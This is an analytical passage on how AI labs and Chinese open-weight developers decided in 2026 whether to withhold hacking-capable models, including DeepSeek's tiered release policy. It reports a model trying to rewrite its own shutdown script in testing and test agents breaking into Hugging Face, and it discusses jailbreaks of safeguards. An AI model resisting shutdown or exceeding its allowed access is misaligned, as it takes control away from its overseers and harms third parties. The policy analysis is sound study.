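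OpenAI also restricted access to a model that was more willing to help with hacking than its public one. In late April it released GPT-5.5, its most capable model at the time, to everyone, with safeguards. Two weeks later it gave a small group GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it did not expect to be much better at hacking. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates the difference with a well-known software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an attack that exploits the flaw. For approved defenders, GPT-5.5 writes the attack but won't try it on a live server, and GPT-5.5-Cyber does both.

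In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that only governments and trusted partners would get Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, because the technology could help attackers as well as defenders. Google had built it on one of its smaller, cheaper models, so it wasn't holding back its strongest general model. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published no selection criteria and no date for a general release. In September, Google expanded the arrangement into the Fairwind Program (Flynn, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, 2026).

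Google had more opportunity than OpenAI to imitate Anthropic, since it was a Glasswing partner and had used Mythos itself. But all three companies' models were getting better at hacking at about the same time, and each company would have been blamed for a disaster, so they could have reached similar policies without caring what the others thought. OpenAI may also have influenced Anthropic. When Anthropic split its model into a guarded public version and a less guarded private one in June, it adopted an arrangement much like the one OpenAI already had. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the laboratories as converging on selective access.

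### What the announcements gave away

None of these companies kept the capability itself secret. Anthropic withheld Mythos but announced that an AI model could find serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, and it published the model's test scores. Gidney's warning about announcing a secret also applies here.

Anthropic also gave its rivals a hint by attributing Mythos's hacking skills to the model's general ability at coding and reasoning. A competitor could conclude that it would get a similar model by continuing to improve its own, without any special method. Most competitors were already improving their models, so the hint probably made little difference.

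Anthropic had good reasons to speak publicly. It could hardly ask 50 organizations to search their software for flaws without saying why, and thousands of others needed to know that attacks might increase. After the leak, it also had little left to hide. Silence would have left the public unaware of what the company had built.

How much the delay helped depends on how quickly defenders could use it. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. But by November, maintainers had a backlog of reported flaws that would take years to clear at their current pace. A year's head start would give them time to fix the worst flaws, if they knew which those were, but not most of the backlog.

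Anthropic also uses Fable 5's classifiers to try to slow down rivals directly. They check for distillation, which is training one model on another's answers, and pass suspected attempts to the older model. Anthropic says it worries that someone could copy most of Fable 5's abilities and release them without safeguards. But the same check protects Anthropic from competitors who want a cheap copy, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic is motivated by safety and how much by commercial advantage.

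### Papers that stay inside

The laboratories are more secretive about how they build their models than about what the models can do. The Mythos system card has a few paragraphs on the training data, which it describes as a proprietary mix of public web pages, other datasets and text written by AI models. The rest of its 244 pages are mostly about testing.

Google DeepMind had long been an exception, known for publishing important research. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*, that this was changing. Current and former researchers described a stricter review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some said the company was most reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look bad. One of them could not imagine DeepMind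 now publishing the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. A person close to the company answered that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

According to the researchers, laboratories imposed these restrictions mainly to stay competitive, which makes them trade secrecy rather than withholding for safety. A rule that also holds back unflattering results could even make AI more dangerous by hiding evidence that a model is unsafe.

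Commercial secrecy can delay the spread of a dangerous method just as well as a safety rule can. It also gives a company people used to reviewing papers and researchers used to waiting for approval. Google could ask the same reviewers to look for dangerous methods. But once a dangerous method lost its commercial value, the company would no longer have a competitive reason to keep it secret. Researchers would also have little reason to believe the company when it said that a particular paper was too dangerous to publish, after so often hearing "strategic" as the reason for withholding papers.

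### Should some models never come out?

By November 2026 people at the laboratories were discussing much stricter withholding. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about internal debates at the two companies. It reports that both had unreleased models far more capable than the ones they sold, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

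An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In this view, the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

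Anthropic's reply is convincing about accidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and some of the models involved had never been released. As with altered viruses, withholding a model keeps it away from criminals but doesn't protect anybody from what the model does while its developer is using it.

The reply undermines the idea that a company has dealt with a dangerous model by not selling it. It doesn't show that releasing the model would be safer, since release adds the risk of misuse to the risk of accidents. People who want to stop training are more consistent on this point, although a single company that stopped would face the last-holdout problem.

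Keeping models internal would also concentrate their benefits. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Anthropic could share the proof without sharing the model, and some people quoted by Mills favor offering outsiders the results of such models in science and business. But a few companies would then decide which problems to work on, and they would have the best tools for building the next model. Outside researchers would learn about its dangers mostly from the people who built it.

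### Publicity and revenue

The announcement of Mythos reminded many people of GPT-2. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in an AI newsletter, said that Anthropic's caution might be justified but that there were "elements of a publicity stunt." It pointed out that a company with the best model loses little by creating excitement while it prepares a commercial version. When the article appeared, 99% of the flaws Mythos had found remained unfixed, so outsiders could check very few of Anthropic's claims.

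In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but thought the caution was warranted this time. He looked up one of the reported flaws, in the operating system OpenBSD, and confirmed that the faulty code was 27 years old and that the maintainers had just fixed it. Maintainers of other major projects were also saying that AI-written reports, which used to be mostly rubbish, had suddenly become good. OpenAI could not offer evidence like this in 2019, because it was warning about fake news that nobody had written yet.

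Anthropic gave up some revenue by keeping Mythos off the general market for nine weeks, and it gave away a lot of usage. This makes its concern more believable, though less so if the model was too expensive to sell widely. The price has since fallen from $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that models read) to $8 for *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Restricted access can also be good business. Axios reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them use Mythos. A security company whose rivals have access can hardly do without it, and the laboratory can sell a dangerous product while looking responsible. This commercial advantage helps the practice spread, just as it helped secrecy spread after GPT-3.

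A harder test of whether a company will hold back a model would be one it could sell only by taking a serious risk. Anthropic has since become a public company, and its shareholders may be less patient than its founders. Before the listing, Bove (2026) suggested in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the prospect of selling shares gave the company a reason to avoid conflict with the government. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

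### Laws on disclosure and competition

A norm of withholding also has to fit with laws that require companies to disclose risks. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that New York and California have passed laws on the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it and to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, so a company that never sells a model still has some duties under the law.

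The act lets developers remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and justify the removal as far as those concerns allow. Crootof recommended roughly this approach to the pretext problem. The law does not require companies to release weights or training methods, so it mainly restricts the withholding of bad news.

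When a company releases a model to a few partners at a time, it can be unclear when its duty to disclose begins. Anthropic's policy required it to discuss the risks of any significantly more capable model when deploying it. It published this discussion for Mythos on April 7, but some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the discussion was therefore late.

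Competition law creates a more basic problem, because a norm requires companies to expect the same restraint from one another. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the plaintiffs cite the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down as evidence of an illegal agreement. American courts usually require proof that companies agreed to act together, not just that they behaved alike. But people build a norm largely by saying publicly what everyone ought to do, and cautious lawyers may now advise executives to stop doing so.

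Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what they would allow.

After the June dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. It proposed four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Sharing a scale is less risky than some other kinds of cooperation because each company still decides for itself when to release a model. It could also make a norm more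 precise, since companies and governments currently disagree about whether a given jailbreak is serious.

### What laboratories feel they must explain

In 2019 only withholding a model needed an explanation, but by 2026 companies were also explaining their releases. Anthropic gave reasons for withholding Mythos in April, and in June it wrote at length about why it was safe to release Fable 5. OpenAI argued in April that its safeguards were good enough for wide release of its current models. These justifications suggest, by Finnemore and Sikkink's test, that a company is now expected to have a reason for releasing a model that is very good at hacking.

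The expectation is narrow. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to everyone and presented wide access as a principle. None of the three companies, however, has claimed that it would be acceptable to sell strangers a model with its hacking safeguards switched off. They disagree about how many people should get access to such a model and how to choose them, but they all check who is asking for it. This is probably the closest thing the leading closed laboratories have to a publication norm.

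It is still weak evidence of a norm in the full sense. The companies were addressing customers, investors and officials at least as much as other researchers, and after June they had good reason to fear the officials. All three companies also profit from controlling access. The evidence would be stronger if one of them sold a hacking model without safeguards to any paying customer, and the others condemned it despite having nothing to gain by doing so.

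## Whether developers of open-weight models join

The closed laboratories check who is asking before they switch off a model's hacking safeguards, but nobody checks who downloads an open-weight model. Once a developer posts the weights of a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, anyone with enough computing power can run it and remove its safeguards, however careful Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been. A norm of withholding therefore depends heavily on the developers of open-weight models. The closed laboratories' restraint delays wider access to such capabilities until one of these developers catches up, and the lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough estimate of that delay.

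### A lag of about half a year

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 16, 2026) gives the latest estimate for hacking, which puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025 (UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two organizations use different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean that the gap has started to widen.

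The estimated lag is different on other tests. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, open-weight models have trailed by an average of only four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers tune their models to the public tests, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag.

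Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. If the lag in hacking stayed at six or seven months, open-weight models would match it by October or November. UK AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers can repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. In any case, half a year is a short time for software maintainers who already have a backlog of several years.

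The lag also doesn't account for price. In UK AISI's tests, one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

### From a leaked model to Kimi K3

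In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online. Any one recipient can make a set of weights public. Meta released the next version openly that July. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese laboratories at first built their own models on top of Llama.

DeepSeek surprised the industry in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that could reason through problems step by step. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had first retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the result added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. OpenAI so judged its release partly by what its competitors had released.

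By the summer of 2026, the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. On July 16, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 1,900 times as many as GPT-2. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 in one public ranking and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot later released the weights under a custom license (TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

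American and British government testers examined K3 before Moonshot released the weights, and were less impressed by its hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 was also given 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and never managed to use one to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so with about half. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

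### Who defends openness

Also in July 2026, more than 270 organizations signed a letter supporting open-weight models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal. The signatories are defending an entrenched norm against a new one, so they have the advantages that Bloomfield attributes to "antipreneurs." Both sides have a financial interest. Amodei's company sells access to closed models that compete with free ones, and organizations that build on free models would have to pay more without them.

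Outside the United States, the argument about power is probably the most important. If a few American companies have all the best models, those companies and their government decide who can use them. Foreign users of Fable 5 learned in June how quickly an order from Washington could cut them off. Nobody can cut off a business that runs downloaded weights on its own computers. However, the largest open-weight models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, so most users still depend on a company to run the model for them, although they can choose which one.

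Supporters also argue that open weights help defenders. Moonshot says open weights let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) makes a similar argument from the July attack on Hugging Face. Closed laboratories can answer that they now give vetted defenders special access. But Anthropic aims to decide on the simplest applications within two days, which may be too slow for a hospital under attack.

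Researchers also need access to weights. UK AISI describes the release of a dangerous open-weight model as a "persistent and irreversible risk," yet some of its own safety research depends on having weights to study. This need is a strong reason to keep releasing capable models, but a weaker reason to release the ones best at hacking, because researchers can answer many questions about how models work with a year-old model.

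Open releases also bring national advantage. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains that they have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut the high prices of American ones. They also attract investors and talented staff to startups. American limits on chip sales make it hard for Chinese companies to serve many users while training their next models, so they give up less by releasing weights than Anthropic would. Demand is strong, and one executive told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

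The main argument on the other side concerns control. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) argues that most AI policy assumes a small number of developers who can be supervised, and that releasing weights as capable as K3's invalidates that assumption. He also expects it to produce a boom in new businesses. People who accept both claims can still disagree about which models to release, so Özcan and colleagues recommend releasing models in tiers instead of choosing between open and closed.

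### China wants both

China's leader, Xi Jinping, said in a speech in Shanghai on July 17 that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Some observers took this as a decision in favor of open weights. Webster disagrees, because in the same speech Xi called for AI to be secure and controllable and for better measures against loss of control. Chinese officials have long insisted on both development and security, even when the two conflict, and Webster thinks they had not yet decided how to balance them in this case.

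The Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing weights. Since it allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, it evidently didn't consider them an unacceptable risk. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the government's mind, because people in China who used a downloaded model to organize against the Communist Party would still have to communicate over closely monitored platforms. He thinks officials are more likely to act once open-weight models threaten China's own computers. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought regulation might soon change.

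In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that help find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If officials counted posting weights online as an export, the rules could cover open-weight models, since a developer can't post a file for the public and keep foreigners from downloading it. The United States had earlier avoided this problem with a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

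### Making models worse at hacking

About a week after China published its draft, Moonshot announced that it had deliberately weakened a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had removed material about hacking from the training data and from the practice tasks used later in training, much as Evo 2's developers had left out viral genomes. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot also aims never to be the first to release weights for a model that hacks better than any existing one.

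K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar model without these precautions scored 90.5%. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often. It still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot was planning to give the public a model that was better at hacking, though not as good as it could have been. People who download the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

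Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026) reports that Tencent removed offensive hacking skills from its Hy4 model but kept defensive ones. Alibaba has also announced that it will reduce the hacking abilities of its advanced models.

### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it decides whether to release a model. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. For each one, DeepSeek asks what a model can do, whether the model is inclined to do it, and whether the available precautions reduce the danger to an acceptable level. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the document.

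DeepSeek sells access to its models through its own website and service and also posts their weights, and the two now need separate approvals. The posted weights don't include the filters on DeepSeek's servers, so the company will test every model it intends to post with those filters switched off. In a recent evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned from the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI, V4-Pro tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the filters on and 40% with them off (ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026)).

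DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available and the leading closed models that outsiders can use. It uses this comparison to place the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before posting the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed ones | An analysis of how close the model comes to "red lines," precautions against misuse, and approval by an ethics committee |
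| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | The same analysis and approval, plus a documented safety margin below the red lines |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns models to tiers separately for each kind of risk. A model that was mediocre overall but outstanding at designing toxins would still be in the top tier for biology. At L2, DeepSeek also has to consider releasing the model in stages and prefer precautions that keep working after release, which would favor filtering the training data over filtering answers on a server.

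The red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek uses expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits to decide how close a model is to the red lines. It hasn't promised to publish its analysis of the safety margin, but it has promised that the published description of each new model will summarize the test results and give reasons for the release.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026)). DeepSeek keeps the people who evaluate models separate from those who release them, but some committee members presumably want the product to succeed.

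The top tier, L3, would have had little effect so far, though it sounds strict. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight model was half a year behind the closed ones at hacking, so no open-weight model would have been in L3 for its hacking ability. For now the important tier is L2, which covers any model that would set a new open-weight record. DeepSeek can still post the weights of such a model if its own committee agrees.

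A model that fails the test for open release may still pass the one for DeepSeek's paid service. The policy could therefore give the company a pretext to start charging for its best model, the same problem OpenAI faced over GPT-4. DeepSeek seems aware that readers may suspect this, since it opens the document by reaffirming its commitment to open weights.

It is also unclear whether the policy still applies in this form. On December 4, 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. The report gives no reason, and other people had already saved copies.

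### How a rival's release loosens the rules

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have done. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 out of 100 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. Suppose also that DeepSeek has two finished models, which score 70 and 82.

| What happens | Best open-weight score | Best closed score | DeepSeek's 70 model | DeepSeek's 82 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
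| Starting point | 60 | 80 | L2 | L3 |
| A rival posts weights that score 72 | 72 | 80 | L1 | L3 |
| A closed laboratory sells a model that scores 90 | 72 | 90 | L1 | L2 |

The rival's release means DeepSeek's weaker model no longer needs the committee's approval, and the closed laboratory's launch means the stronger one no longer needs a documented safety margin, even though neither model has changed. If DeepSeek then posts the 82 model, every other developer with the same rule can post anything below 82 with only an ordinary assessment.

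The idea behind this is sensible, because a model that scores 70 won't help criminals much if they can already download one that scores 72. But the lower-scoring model might help them somewhat if it were far cheaper to run, as V4-Pro was in the British tests, and a rule that compares only abilities could miss that.

The larger problem is that small steps add up. Two developers could take turns beating each other by two points, each correctly finding that its latest model adds little to the danger, until both had passed a level that neither would have chosen to reach in one jump. DeepSeek has partly anticipated this by requiring its assessments to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, and by keeping its red lines fixed when a rival releases something. But a model in L1 doesn't need the red-line analysis. Once anybody has posted a model beyond a red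 line, DeepSeek could classify a slightly weaker one as L1, and only its general promise not to release models with unacceptable risks would prevent it from releasing that model.

Conversely, if closed laboratories keep their best models to themselves, the reference score stays at 80, and DeepSeek's 82 model stays in the strictest tier. DeepSeek is in effect offering to hold back for as long as others do, like a member of Granovetter's crowd with a high threshold. Developers who make such offers can help one another keep holding back, but the least cautious developer with a competitive model sets the standard for all of them.

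### Similar clauses elsewhere

Western developers have written comparable conditions into their own rules. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed and announce the adjustment, and it must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed something similar, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which a model can't do if an equally good one is already available.

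Other clauses deal with theft. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law, exempts from its security duties any model less capable than one the public can download. One developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) limits its duty to protect unreleased weights in much the same way. These exemptions are easier to defend than the ones about release, because a thief gains nothing by stealing a model worse than one he can download for free.

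OpenAI's ordinary rule is supposed to apply whatever its rivals do, and its clause requires the company to declare any exception publicly. DeepSeek's adjustment is automatic, so a model could move down a tier without an announcement. This makes DeepSeek's rule more predictable in one sense, since outsiders can compare test scores, but it also means the company has one less occasion to explain itself. Most such rules are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed those of twelve developers and found it hard to predict from them what a company would decide or to tell whether it had kept its word. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score only 54% in the review, three times the median.

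### A cascade, or something else?

Within six weeks, Moonshot, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek all announced some limit on what they would give away, which is how a norm cascade might begin. DeepSeek also promises to explain each release. If offering excuses is a sign of a norm, this suggests that developers of open-weight models have begun to feel that they owe people a reason for posting weights. Concordia AI fits Acharya's description of a credible insider. It is a Chinese organization, and DeepSeek has added Concordia's red lines to its own existing commitment to openness.

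But a cascade requires pressure from those who have already adopted the norm, and there is little sign of such pressure. None of the four companies is known to have criticized another for releasing too much. All four were also reacting to the same run of hacking incidents. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had already signed joint safety commitments in December 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and the strongest open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 were released after that.

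Regulation explains more of the details. DeepSeek's four risks match the four listed in the European code for developers to assess, except that the European list also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. The document's title also uses the European law's term, "systemic risk." The European Commission has been able to enforce that law against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. In China, draft export controls gave DeepSeek a reason to show officials that it could supervise itself.

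The government's draft doesn't explain Moonshot's data filtering as well. Filtering has to happen before training, so Moonshot must have decided to do it well before the government published anything. It may have known what the government was planning, or it may just have been worried.

DeepSeek could also have had its own reasons. It had just received an uncomfortable report about V4-Pro, and it may want to be able to sell its best model without giving it away. The evidence so far makes the policy look more like preparation for regulators than a response to pressure from other developers, though both the European code and the Chinese framework draw on ideas that safety researchers had promoted for years. The companies' next actions should help distinguish between these explanations.

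| What to watch | If a norm is spreading | If regulators are the cause | If DeepSeek decided for its own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival posts weights that DeepSeek would put in L3 | Other developers object, and the rival makes excuses | Officials object, and developers mostly stay quiet | DeepSeek says little and uses the looser tier |
| Governments weaken their rules | Developers keep their policies | The policies lapse | DeepSeek keeps the parts that suit it |
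| DeepSeek builds a model in L3 | It withholds the weights even if it loses users | It does what officials prefer | It follows its own view of the risk, or of the profit |
| Developers whom these regulators can't reach | They adopt similar limits | They carry on as before | They carry on as before |

The first of these would be the most informative, because people reveal what they expect of one another when somebody breaks a rule. It would also be the riskiest way to find out, since the weights would already be public. DeepSeek could provide evidence more safely by putting its document back online, with or without changes, and then naming a model it had decided not to post.
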